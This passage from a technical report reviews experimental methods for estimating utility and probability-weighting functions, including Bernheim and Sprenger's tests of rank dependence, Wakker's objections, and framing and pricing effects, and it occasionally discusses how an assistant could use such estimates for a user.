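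Drichoutis and Lusk gave the list, in euros, to 100 students in Greece and left out 16 who failed the comprehension check in the last row. The best fit for the rest had an r of 0.004, which makes u practically a straight line, and a γ of 0.50. Someone with these values who made no errors would switch in row eight, which under expected utility implies an r between 0.68 and 0.97. An assistant would act very differently under these two interpretations of the same choice. With a straight u and γ = 0.50, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $35 to that person. With r = 0.8 and no weighting, it is worth about $3.

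Drichoutis and Lusk built a second list in which every chance is 50% and the amounts vary. It gives more information about u but covers only one point on w. They combined the r from this list with the γ from the Holt-Laury list and predicted the same students' choices in a third list. The combination predicted about 83% of choices correctly, no more than the Holt-Laury estimates did alone, but it assigned more accurate probabilities to the choices, mainly when the payoffs were five times as large. This was a fairly easy test, since the third list used the same four amounts as the Holt-Laury list.

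The two lists also give different values for w(0.5), the only point on w that both measure. At the lower stakes, the students' w(0.5) was 0.58 on the second list (not significantly different from 0.5) and about 0.35 on the fitted Holt-Laury curve. At the higher stakes, the two figures were 0.37 and 0.31.

### What the parameters of w mean

Tversky and Kahneman's formula has a single parameter, γ. At γ = 1 the curve is the diagonal, and as γ falls below 1 the curve becomes both flatter in the middle and lower. Because one parameter controls both, the formula cannot fit some people's choices. For any γ, w(0.5) is at most one half, so an analyst who uses this formula can never find that someone gives extra weight to the better outcome of an even gamble, as about a third of the participants did in van de Kuilen and Wakker's midweight experiment.

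Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed another formula, which in its two-parameter version is

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

The parameter α controls how strongly the weight responds to differences in probability, and values below 1 give an inverse-S curve. Raising β lowers the whole curve, which represents a more pessimistic person. If β = 1, the curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever α is. If α = 1, the formula reduces to p^β, so β = 2 gives the pessimistic curve p².

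| Formula | Parameters | w(0.05) | w(0.50) | w(0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky-Kahneman | γ = 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Tversky-Kahneman | γ = 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Prelec | α = 0.65, β = 1 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Prelec | α = 0.65, β = 1.3 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Prelec | α = 1, β = 2 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Psychologists interpret the height of the curve as reflecting how attractive a person finds taking a chance, a matter of motivation. They interpret its steepness as reflecting how well she discriminates between probabilities, a matter of cognition. Fitted parameters capture these two factors only roughly. *Measuring Probabilistic Risk Attitudes* (2025) therefore introduces formal measures of attractiveness and discriminability that work for both small and large probabilities and for any weighting function, including one that jumps near 0 or 1. Researchers can use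 these measures to compare people whose curves come from different formulas, though any error in the curve also affects the measures.

### Random error

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a fit also needs a rule for how error enters. A common one is the logit rule,

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−s[V(A) − V(B)]))

where V is the RDU value of each option and s is the person's sensitivity to the difference. If s = 0, she chooses at random. If A is worth 5 units more than B, she picks it 73% of the time with s = 0.2 and 99% of the time with s = 1. Multiplying the probabilities of all her actual choices gives the likelihood, and the computer searches for the u, w and s that make it as large as possible.

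The rule assumes that her values are fixed and that noise is added on top. *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents* (Wilcox, 2016) shows that if the values themselves vary, they can produce an apparent w where none exists. An invented person might always maximise expected utility, but with a u that is x² half the time and √x the other half. The sure amount she values as much as a chance p of 100 is then 100√p when u is x², and 100p² when it is √x. Her average answers are about 11 for a 5% chance, 48 for an even chance and 94 for a 95% chance. Plotted against p, these averages form an inverse-S that crosses the diagonal at 0.38, as if she weighted probabilities.

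A participant may complete a ten-row price list with a single decision, by picking the row at which to switch and filling in the rest to match. If so, an analyst who assumes ten independent errors will be far too confident in the estimates.

### Borrowing information from other people

Even 70 choices are few for estimating u, w and error for one person, and separate fits can mistake noise for a real difference between people. Hierarchical models reduce this problem by assuming that everyone's parameters come from a common distribution, which is estimated from all participants together. Suppose γ averages 0.70 in a population, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and one woman's answers alone give an estimate of 0.40, with a standard error of 0.20. Weighting the population average and her separate estimate by their precision (one over the variance) gives a combined estimate of 0.64. If more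 questions reduce the standard error to 0.05, the combined estimate falls to 0.46. Combined estimates are more stable than separate ones, but an assistant using them would treat an unusual user as nearly average until she had answered many questions.

Richard (2022), in *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes*, fitted a hierarchical model to the choices of 139 students and staff at a Moldovan university. Each made 70 choices between lotteries and had a one-in-three chance of playing one for real. Those who played earned more than half an average week's salary. Giving everyone the same u did not reduce the model's accuracy in predicting choices, but giving everyone the same w reduced it sharply. People differed mostly in the height of w. If this holds more widely, an assistant could assume a typical u and use most of its questions to find out how optimistic or pessimistic its user is.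 No model that assumes stable preferences could have predicted these choices perfectly, because participants who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only about 70% of the time.

In a mixture model, the analyst assumes that there are a few distinct types of people, estimates each type's parameters and share of the population, and then uses each person's answers to calculate the probability that she belongs to each type. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality*, applied this to two Swiss data sets and a Chinese one, all with real gains and losses. In each, roughly 80% of people weighted probabilities nonlinearly. The other 20% weighted them almost linearly and behaved much as if they were maximising the average payoff. The model assigned nearly everyone to one type with a probability close to 1. Knowing a user's type would tell an assistant most of what it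 needs to know about her weighting if she belongs to the smaller group, but much less if she belongs to the larger one, since Bruhin and colleagues report that the strength of the weighting varied.

Adaptive methods choose each question based on the answers so far. The program keeps a list of plausible parameter values, with a probability for each, and asks the question whose answer should narrow the list the most. The person in the earlier example values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 40. If a curved u explains this, she would value an even chance of 200 or 100 at about 148, and if w explains it, at 140. Offering her a choice between that second lottery and a sure 144 separates the two explanations, while another question about 100 or nothing would do little to separate them. Toubia and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2013. A wrong answer does less damage than in a trade-off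 chain, because the program allows for error and can revise its estimates, but it can still lead to a run of uninformative questions.

### The usual inverse-S and an exception

Estimates from certainty equivalents mostly agree. Tversky and Kahneman fitted each of their 25 students separately and obtained a median exponent of 0.88 for u, along with the γ of 0.61. Drichoutis and Lusk put the usual range of γ in the literature at 0.56 to 0.71. Gonzalez and Wu (1999) studied only ten people but had each of them value 165 gambles. They used a formula with separate parameters for height and curvature, and their median curve gives an even chance a weight of about 0.44 and a 5% chance a weight of about 0.17. Certainty equivalents from different countries also show that people tolerate less risk as the probability of winning rises and, less regularly, more risk as the probability of losing rises.

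In *Unusual Estimates of Probability Weighting Functions*, Wilcox (2023) reached a different result. He used only choices between pairs of lotteries and assumed no formula for u or w, though he had to assume a model of error. He usually found that most people were "optimists", who gave the best outcomes more weight than their probability, at every probability.

Wilcox explains this by the choice of questions. When two options have similar probabilities, such as 10% and 11%, people may treat them as equal and compare only the prizes. Their choices then look as if w were flat between 10% and 11%. Most of Wilcox's pairs were not likely to prompt this shortcut. In a third experiment he added pairs that were, and the estimated curves became flatter. So part of the flat middle of the usual inverse-S may come from the shortcut, and that part need not carry over to decisions where the shortcut is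 unavailable.

Estimates from pairwise choices do not always show that people are optimistic. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* reports an experiment in which participants each made 100 pairwise choices, some framed as losses. Expected utility or RDU fitted almost all participants best, and RDU fitted the majority best. Most participants seemed to ignore the framing and evaluate the net payment, which counts against CPT and is in tension with the evidence for loss aversion from Bleichrodt and colleagues.

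### Four methods, one group of people

Comparisons between studies leave open whether the people or the methods differ. Zhou and Hey (2017), in *Context matters*, had the same 96 people answer questions of four kinds:

- Price lists had ten rows each, and the software enforced a single switching point.
- Pairwise choices appeared one at a time.
- In the valuation task, participants moved a slider to pick their preferred version of a lottery, which revealed its certainty equivalent.
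- In the allocation task, they divided 100 tokens between two possible events.

Zhou and Hey then fitted expected utility and RDU to each person's answers, separately for each method. They left out 20 people for whom at least one fit failed. The table gives the median parameters under RDU, where r sets the curvature of u and γ sets the shape of Tversky and Kahneman's w. The last two columns show what a person with both median values would pay for two lotteries.

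| Method | Questions | r | γ | Even chance of £15 or £5 | 5% chance of £15, otherwise nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price lists | 48 | 0.00 | 0.65 | £9.40 | £1.80 |
| Pairwise choices | 80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | £9.40 | £0.20 |
| Valuation | 54 | 0.24 | 0.91 | £9.70 | £0.40 |
| Allocation | 81 | 0.95 | 1.01 | £8.70 | under £0.01 |

Estimates from price lists and from pairwise choices imply the same value for the even gamble, but all of the caution comes from w in the price-list estimates, while most of it comes from u in the pairwise estimates. For the long shot, which pays 75p on average, the two implied values differ by a factor of nine. Only the price lists gave a median γ in the range usually reported in the literature.

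Zhou and Hey's methods barely agreed on which people had a higher γ, so the differences between methods were not just a matter of one giving everyone a higher γ. Between pairs of methods, the correlations of people's γ ranged from 0.02 to 0.22, and those of r ranged from 0.10 to 0.43. When Zhou and Hey kept the method and switched from expected utility to RDU, the correlations of r were between 0.77 and 0.92. Estimated risk aversion therefore depended much more on how they asked than on which theory they assumed.

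Some of the disagreement must be noise. Participants answered 263 questions, counting each price list as one, and fatigue or a few extreme estimates can lower correlations. The methods also used different error models, because an error in choosing between lotteries differs from an error in placing a slider. More questions of the same kind would not obviously help, since 48 price lists and 80 pairwise choices are already far more than any user of an assistant would tolerate. Zhou and Hey recommend estimating risk attitudes from the same decisions one wants to explain. An assistant could do this only where its user had already made many similar decisions.

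### Trade-offs between u and w

Fitted parameters of u and w can compensate for each other, as the matching values of the even gamble in the table illustrate. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, Stott (2006) fitted 256 combinations of formulas for u, w and error to the same data and found that how well a formula fit depended on which others it was combined with. He suggested using formulas with one parameter each to limit the problem.

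Babula and Park (2025), in *Parameter Interactions in Cumulative Prospect Theory in Relation to Probability Weighting*, found that with a one-parameter weighting formula, the estimates of u can depend on the direction in which the weights are calculated. They collected paid choices from 70 people and fitted CPT twice, once calculating the weights for losses starting from the worst outcome, as Tversky and Kahneman did, and once starting from the best. Any weighting curve for one direction has an exact counterpart for the other, but the counterpart of a Tversky-Kahneman curve is not itself a Tversky-Kahneman curve. With γ = 0.61, a 5% chance has a weight of 0.13 if it belongs to the outcome where the calculation starts and 0.21 if it belongs to the outcome where it ends, and no value of γ swaps these two weights. When Babula and Park changed the direction, the parameters of u shifted to compensate.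 With Prelec's two-parameter formula, the two versions were equivalent and u stayed stable.

The same kind of trade-off can affect estimates of loss aversion. Babula and Park cite a study by Glöckner and Pachur in which the loss-aversion factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.99 depending on the version of CPT, and was lower when losses had their own weighting parameter. An assistant that combined a loss-aversion factor from one fit with a weighting curve from another could therefore count the same caution twice.

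### How participants are paid

Harrison and Swarthout (2012) point out in *The Independence Axiom and the Bipolar Behaviorist* that the usual practice of paying participants for one randomly drawn choice relies on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it when each is combined with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Expected utility theory includes the axiom, but people who weight probabilities nonlinearly may violate it.

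Suppose a woman has a straight-line u and the inverse-S curve with γ = 0.61, and must choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40. The gamble is worth about $24 to her, so she takes the $30. But if this is one of 30 questions, and only one picked at random will be paid, she is choosing between a 3.3% chance of $30 and a 2.7% chance of $40. Leaving aside what the other questions might pay, these are worth about $3.20 and $3.80 to her, so she should now take the gamble. Experimenters generally assume that people treat each question as if it were the only one, in which case she would still take the $30.

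Harrison and Swarthout compared people who made 30 choices and were paid for one picked at random with people who made a single choice and were paid for it. The estimated weights differed significantly between the two groups. The single-choice group also showed probability weighting, so random payment does not create it, but it does affect how much of it experimenters measure.

Price lists are open to the same objection. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment more often when the choice was part of a list than when it stood alone. The invented woman switches in the same direction. Freeman and colleagues show that random payment combined with preferences that depart from expected utility can explain their result.

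Paying for a single choice avoids the problem but produces only one observation per person, so Harrison and Swarthout had to pool many people's choices and adjust statistically for the differences between them. Their procedure can therefore estimate a group's weighting, but not that of the one person an assistant works for.

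## Experiments on whether an outcome's rank changes its weight

Most of the curves described so far come from lotteries with two outcomes, one of which is often nothing. If u(0) = 0, a chance p of x and otherwise nothing is worth w(p)u(x) under both RDU and rank-independent weighting, in which any outcome with probability p has the weight w(p) wherever it ranks. The two theories can give different values when there are more outcomes. On Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curve, RDU gives a 30% chance a weight of 0.32 if it is the chance of the best outcome, and 0.16 if there is also a 40% chance of something better. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve only to lotteries with two outcomes, so the 0.16 is an extrapolation.

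Lotteries with two prizes above zero contain more information, but an analyst has to know the shape of u to use it. In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) re-examined Tversky and Kahneman's data and found that whether the weights looked rank-dependent depended on the formula they assumed for u. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) scores theories by how much conceivable behaviour they rule out. CPT's score was about 1.5 times as high for a set of three-outcome lotteries as for two-outcome ones, possibly because rank dependence restricts behaviour only for the three-outcome lotteries.

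### A test with three outcomes

Bernheim and Sprenger used lotteries with three outcomes, X, Y and Z, where Y was $24 and Z was $18. In one version, the chances of X, Y and Z were 40%, 30% and 30%. They raised Y by $5 and used price lists to find the reduction in Z, called k, that would cancel the improvement. They repeated this with different values of X, some between $30 and $34, which made X the best outcome, and others between $19 and $23, which put it between Y and Z.

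With π for the decision weights, a person is indifferent when

π_X u(X) + π_Y u(24) + π_Z u(18) = π_X u(X) + π_Y u(29) + π_Z u(18 − k)

The terms in X cancel, which leaves

u(18) − u(18 − k) = (π_Y / π_Z) × [u(29) − u(24)]

Under expected utility or rank-independent weighting, this equation doesn't depend on X, so k should be the same for every X. Under RDU or CPT, π_Z is 1 − w(0.7) because Z is always the worst outcome, but π_Y is w(0.7) − w(0.4) when X is the best outcome and w(0.3) when X is in the middle. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, these two values of π_Y are 0.16 and 0.32, so k should fall by about half when X moves from the middle to become the best outcome.

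The table compares the observed changes with predictions from *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, an earlier version of the paper. These predictions use Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for both u and w.

| Chances of X, Y and Z | Predicted k, X in the middle | Predicted k, X best | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | $5.17 | $3.88 | −25% | +3% |
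| 40%, 30%, 30% | $3.22 | $1.67 | −48% | about +1% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | $2.39 | $1.39 | −42% | −3% |

With chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, participants gave up an average of $4.32 when X was in the middle and $4.34 when it was best. None of the three changes was statistically significant, and the data rule out changes in weight of more than 7%. Bernheim and Sprenger also fitted a curve to their own participants' valuations of two-outcome lotteries, and it predicted changes of between 22% and 46%, so the prediction does not depend on Tversky and Kahneman's students being typical.

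Most participants showed almost no change, so the averages are not the result of large changes in opposite directions cancelling out. The change that a participant's own curve predicted was also unrelated to the change in her answers. An assistant that had fitted w to her two-outcome choices could not have predicted how she would treat a middle outcome.

### The same answers are nonlinear in probability

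If w were almost a straight line, RDU would also predict no change in k. Bernheim and Sprenger rule out such a w using the same answers, by comparing questions with the same ranks but different probabilities. Suppose Z's chance falls from 30% to 10% while X's rises from 40% to 60%. If weights were proportional to probabilities and u were a straight line, k would triple, because a reduction in Z would matter only a third as often. In fact, k roughly doubled, from a little over $4 to about $9. A curved u is unlikely to explain the difference, since k would still rise by a factor of 2.6 if u were the square root of money. The last 10% of probability evidently had much more than a third of the weight of the last 30%.

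From such comparisons, Bernheim and Sprenger calculate that w is about 19% less steep between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. But choices did not respond to rank, which under RDU would require w to have the same slope from 0.4 to 0.9. No single w can fit both results, so they reject rank dependence and keep nonlinear weights.

### Wakker's objections

Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, replies that the experiment recorded rules of thumb rather than preferences. He builds on a defence of prospect theory by Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020). He mainly objects that the stakes were trivial. Participants could win around $25, but the two options in each row differed by only $5 in one outcome and a few dollars in another. Participants had to compare such options in nearly 800 rows of price lists. A bored participant may settle on a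 row that seems reasonable and keep choosing it whatever X is.

This would explain why X had no effect, but it fits less well with the strong response to probabilities in the same questions. Participants paid enough attention to change k when the probabilities changed, though they could still have overlooked a less obvious feature such as the rank of X.

Participants may cross out X because it is the same in both options and compare only what is left. The rank of X then cannot matter, which would produce this pattern. Wakker reports that Weber and Kirsner (1997) traced an earlier failure to find rank dependence to this habit, and found rank dependence when they prevented it. Bernheim and Sprenger tried to prevent it in a smaller experiment by raising X by $4 and lowering both Y and Z to compensate, so that the options had no outcome in common. Under CPT, k should jump in one direction when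 X falls below Y and in the other when X falls below Z. The experiment again found no sign of rank dependence. Wakker considers this version even harder for participants to follow and its stakes still too small.

He also objects that the method needs u to be nearly linear, although Bernheim and Sprenger present it as valid for any smooth u. This objection matters less for a finding of no change than for an estimate of how large a change is. The equation above implies that if k is the same for two values of X, π_Y / π_Z is also the same, whatever the shape of u. Even for large changes, the error is small in these lotteries. *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* calculates that the predicted drop in k would hardly differ if u were far more curved than Tversky and Kahneman's, with an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.88.

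The best-supported objection is that an earlier test of this kind, with larger stakes, gave a different result. Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg (2007) measured decision weights in much the same way, using events whose probabilities participants did not know. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, Wakker (2024) puts their average payoff difference at about $13 in 2021 money, correcting his earlier article, which had mistaken Dutch guilders for euros. The main results of the 2007 study supported rank dependence, but some weights changed even though the ranks did not, and the results of two of the six tests violated CPT. Because participants did not know the probabilities, their beliefs about the events could also have affected the weights.

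### The 2022 replication

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, repeated the test online with 697 people in seven conditions, all with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. They displayed the lotteries graphically and had each participant draw 18 outcomes from the distribution to become familiar with the chances. In six conditions, participants stated k directly and could then revise it, so they made nine decisions instead of 585 choices. In some conditions, X, Y and Z were four or sixteen times as large. In some questions, X was a dollar lower in one of the options, so participants could not ignore it as a common outcome. They adjusted k for the difference.

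The new experiment also included values of X below Z. An inverse-S curve gives Z much less weight when it is the middle outcome than when it is the worst, so people should be willing to give up more of it. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, k should roughly triple. Pooled over the seven conditions and rescaled to a $5 improvement in Y, the average k was $4.47 with X worst, $4.34 with X in the middle and $4.39 with X best. The differences are 3% or less, with standard errors of about three percentage points. The questions with the missing dollar gave $4.38, $4.34 and $4.32.

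One condition departed from this pattern, with outcomes four times as large, a $20 improvement in Y, and real payment for one participant in twenty. People gave up about $14 of Z when X was in the middle and about $16 when X was best. CPT with an inverse-S curve predicts a change in the opposite direction, though a mildly pessimistic w would produce this one. In a condition with hypothetical payoffs sixteen times as large, k rose by about 18% when X fell below Z. CPT predicts a rise, but this one was far short of tripling. Both changes are barely significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant change in fourteen such comparisons.

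Wakker points out that most conditions raised the outcomes but left the $5 difference unchanged, and that the difference gives people a reason to think. He singles out the condition with the $20 improvement because only it had both real payments and a difference he considers worth bothering about. The condition with the largest improvement, $80, showed no significant change, but its payoffs were hypothetical. He also warns that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. This warning is fair for the single conditions, which had about 100 people each. But the pooled estimates are precise enough to exclude changes of more than about 10%, and conventional curves predict changes several times larger.

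Wakker announced in 2023 that Hirshman and Wu would repeat the original experiment with corrected procedures. They do not appear to have published results by late 2026, so there is still no large test with known probabilities, real payments and substantial differences between the options.

### What giving up rank would cost

If weights depend only on probabilities, splitting an outcome into several slightly different ones can greatly change a lottery's value. Wakker's example is a lottery with 100 equally likely outcomes. One pays nothing, and the other 99 pay slightly different amounts between 1.00001 and 1.00099. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, a 1% chance has a weight of about 0.055, so the 99 weights add up to almost 5.5. With an exponent of 0.88 for u, the rank-independent formula values the lottery the same as a sure 6.9, more than six times the most it can pay. RDU, with the same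 u and w, values it at about 0.90. If the 99 outcomes all paid exactly 1, the rank-independent formula would also give about 0.90, because it would treat them as a single outcome with a 99% chance.

This violates stochastic dominance far more badly than the example with p² earlier in the report. An assistant that used the formula would give up a sure 6 for a lottery that always returns less than 1.01. The problem would come up often, because an investment has many possible returns and an analyst's choice of how finely to divide them is arbitrary.

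Bernheim and Sprenger accept that violations of dominance are a serious flaw, and they tested whether people commit the violations that rank-independent weights predict. They split one outcome of a two-outcome lottery into two, one slightly above the original and one slightly below. Standard rank-independent weights predict a sudden rise in the certainty equivalent after the split, while CPT predicts no sudden change. Participants instead valued the lottery distinctly less after the split. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people use rank-independent weights but dislike lotteries with more outcomes.

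Wakker doubts that this dislike is general. He found 17 papers on the number of outcomes. People mostly preferred more outcomes in nine of them and fewer in three, and in the other five the two preferences were about equally common. He also shows that adding such a dislike to rank-independent weights does not remove the violations of dominance. Critics of RDU therefore have evidence against its treatment of middle outcomes, but no replacement that an assistant could safely apply to a decision with many outcomes.

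### Birnbaum's tests

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has collected evidence against rank-dependent theories of a different kind, from pairs of choices in which the theories allow some combinations of answers and forbid others. One pair concerns how an experimenter describes a lottery. People choose between

- an 85% chance of 100, a 10% chance of 50 and a 5% chance of 50, and
- an 85% chance of 100, a 10% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 7.

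They also chose between the same lotteries with identical outcomes merged. The first then offered an 85% chance of 100 and a 15% chance of 50, and the second a 95% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 7. RDU and CPT require the same choice both times, but the pattern of choices changed. These choices were hypothetical, and Bernheim and Sprenger found no such effect when they compared split and merged lotteries using real payments.

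Another of Birnbaum's tests needs no identical outcomes. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of $100 and chooses between two options for the remaining 20%. The safe option gives a 10% chance of $45 and a 10% chance of $40, and the risky option gives a 10% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $10. Now suppose the $100 is lowered to $90 in both options, and the $45 is lowered to $40. Under RDU, lowering the $100 affects both options equally, because it is the best outcome in each and has the same 80% chance. Lowering the $45 hurts only the safe option, so anyone who chose the risky option before should choose it again. *Entropic Decision Making* (2020) cites results from a test with this structure, in which about 52% of people took the risky option before the change and about 29% took it afterward.

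Wakker considers one of these findings a more serious violation of rank dependence than Bernheim and Sprenger's. CPT with an inverse-S curve predicts that an outcome gains weight when it moves from the middle to the top or bottom. Birnbaum and McIntosh (1996), who moved a common outcome in much the same way as Bernheim and Sprenger, found that it lost weight. Several later studies confirmed this, including one of small farmers in Uganda. The result suggests that rank does matter, but in the opposite direction to the usual curve. The change in the one paid condition of the 2022 replication that had larger differences was also in this direction.

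Birnbaum's findings also cast doubt on the idea that people simply ignore outcomes shared by the lotteries they are comparing. In *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008) point out that the research contradicting CPT also contradicts this idea. Birnbaum's own models let the weights depend on how a lottery is divided into outcomes. Wakker calls these models the most advanced account of such effects but considers them unsuitable for economics because they are sensitive to wording and violate dominance.

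Bernheim and Sprenger are sceptical of tests that count violations. People who make random errors contradict themselves most often when two options are almost equally good, so a high count may only mean that the options were close. Valuations can mislead too. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) considers people whose weighting varies at random around expected utility, with deviations equally likely in either direction. It proves that comparing their valuations gives a biased test of one of Allais's patterns, in which people stop preferring the likelier prize once both chances shrink by the same factor, whereas a suitable test using pairs of choices is unbiased. The proof does not cover Bernheim and Sprenger's k, but it shows that asking for points of indifference does not always protect against noise.

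### Comparing how well the formulas predict

Researchers can also fit each theory and see which predicts better. *Original and Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Fennema and Wakker, 1997) reanalysed experiments by Lola Lopes, a psychologist who specialised in lotteries with many outcomes, and found that CPT explained them better than the original prospect theory of 1979. Bernheim and Sprenger themselves cite a study of share prices that favours rank dependence. The study treats 60 past monthly returns of a share as equally likely outcomes, so rank-independent weights would all be equal and could not reflect a taste for rare large gains. CPT predicted later returns much better than expected utility did.

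Wakker grants that for lotteries with up to about four outcomes, rank-independent weights may fit students' choices as well as CPT does. In one of the studies he cites, Gonzalez and Wu (2022) extended their earlier study from ten people to 47. They used the u and w fitted to each person's valuations of two-outcome lotteries to predict that person's valuations of 37 three-outcome lotteries. CPT's predictions of the median valuations were usually too low and were off by 6.8% on average, compared with 4.3% for the rank-independent rule. The rank-independent rule did better when the worst outcome was winning nothing, and CPT did better when every outcome was a gain.

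The rank-independent rule describes the median participant slightly more accurately than CPT, but it is less reliable for individuals. It overvalued the lotteries for all 17 people whose w was high. For one participant, it valued a lottery with a top prize of $200 at $257. CPT's errors varied much less from person to person, and it cannot value a lottery above its best outcome. An assistant acting for one user would therefore do better with CPT's weights.

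Comparisons between RDU and CPT do not test whether an outcome's rank changes its weight, because both theories assume that it does. The experiment in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, which favoured RDU, is mainly evidence about reference points. *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory and its implications* reaches a similar result from a review and new data, finding that people differ and that where expected utility fails, RDU describes more of their choices than CPT. Neither result confirms the weights RDU gives to middle outcomes. To find out how a user weights those, an assistant would have to ask her about lotteries with three or more outcomes, using options that differ enough for her to care.

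## Experiments on framing, format and complexity

Under RDU, changing the rank of an outcome should change people's answers, but Bernheim and Sprenger found that it barely did. Other experimenters have found that answers change a good deal with things that should not matter, such as the wording of a question or the other questions on the list. If a person's answer changes while the outcomes and their probabilities stay the same, then u, w or her rate of error must depend on how the experimenter asked. Asking more questions reduces the effect of random error, but if w depends on the questionnaire, the result is only a more precise estimate of a curve that may not apply elsewhere.

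### Gains and losses

In the best-known example, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same programmes described by deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the first group but only 22% of the second, with the other 78% choosing the gamble.

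RDU cannot explain the switch because it has no reference point, but CPT can, because the first description presents gains and the second presents losses. Tversky and Kahneman's later estimates for money suggest how. In the first version, a one-third chance has a weight of 0.34, almost exactly its probability, so w has almost no effect. The certain option wins because u flattens, which makes saving 200 people worth 0.38 as much as saving 600. In the second version, 400 deaths are 0.70 times as bad as 600, but a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a weight of only 0.56, so the gamble is the less bad option. About three-quarters of the gap between 0.70 and 0.56 comes from w and the rest from u. An analyst could not work out this division from the two choices alone.

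The descriptions are also incomplete. For example, "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* reports an experiment with 1,697 people in which the wording still affected choices after the researchers had filled such gaps. But the gaps do change the size of the effect. *Risky Choice Framing with Various Problem Descriptions* repeats, with Chinese participants, an experiment in which Kühberger and Tanner (2010) shortened the description of the gamble. When Kühberger and Tanner left out the chance that nobody would be saved (or that nobody would die), the framing effect could disappear. When they left out the other half, it could grow. A reader can work out the missing half in each case, so neither u nor w explains why leaving it out changes the effect.

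### Choosing and pricing

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered 173 students pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large one. The students first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the students, 73% put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Random error would produce reversals in both directions, but 83% of the students never made the opposite reversal.

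No combination of u and w can fit these answers, because under RDU a person ranks the two bets the same way whether choosing or pricing. Payment by random draw can produce reversals in people who depart from expected utility, for the reason Harrison and Swarthout give, but these bets were hypothetical. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) traced about two-thirds of the reversals they observed to people overpricing the long shot. When people price a bet, they seem to start from the prize and adjust too little for the chance of winning it. Certainty equivalents are also prices, so the same habit would raise the left-hand end of w.

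Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010) tested this with the fourfold pattern, the standard evidence for inverse-S weighting. In this pattern, people take risks when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and avoid them when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. The study found the pattern when participants priced gambles, but when they chose between a gamble and its average payoff, their choices could not be distinguished from random ones. The difference also appeared when the same people did both tasks. This is evidence against treating a curve fitted to prices as a general description of a person's attitude to risk. Pricing may not fully explain the curve, though, because a gamble and its average payoff may be so close in value to a participant that noise hides a weak preference.

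### Described and experienced probabilities

In most of the experiments so far, participants read the probabilities. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) had 50 students do this, while another 50 pressed buttons for as long as they liked and learned about the same gambles from the outcomes that appeared.

| Choice | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or a sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
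| 10% chance of 32, or a sure 3 | 48% | 20% |

Students who sampled the options acted as if they gave the rarer outcome less weight than its probability, the reverse of what an inverse-S curve predicts. Much of this effect comes from small samples rather than from w. The typical student drew about 15 times, or seven or eight times per option. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning has a 48% chance of never seeing a win, and if she sees none, her low opinion of the gamble reflects the draws she saw.

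Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) confirmed the gap between choices from description and choices from experience in a meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, and found that small samples were its largest cause. But some of the gap remained when sampling error was practically absent, and people choosing between a risky and a safe option showed signs of weighting probabilities differently after experience. A curve measured with written percentages may therefore be a better guide to how someone would treat the odds in a medical leaflet than to how she treats delays on a train she takes every day.

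### The other questions on the list

Even the mix of questions can affect the curve. In an experiment with 481 people online and 100 in a laboratory at Yale, each participant made 210 choices between a sure 5 and a lottery, with amounts in cents online and dollars in the laboratory. About half saw lotteries combining five probabilities with 21 amounts, and the rest saw lotteries combining 21 probabilities with five amounts. In both sets, probabilities ranged from 20% to 80% and amounts from 5 to 80, and 25 lotteries appeared in both.

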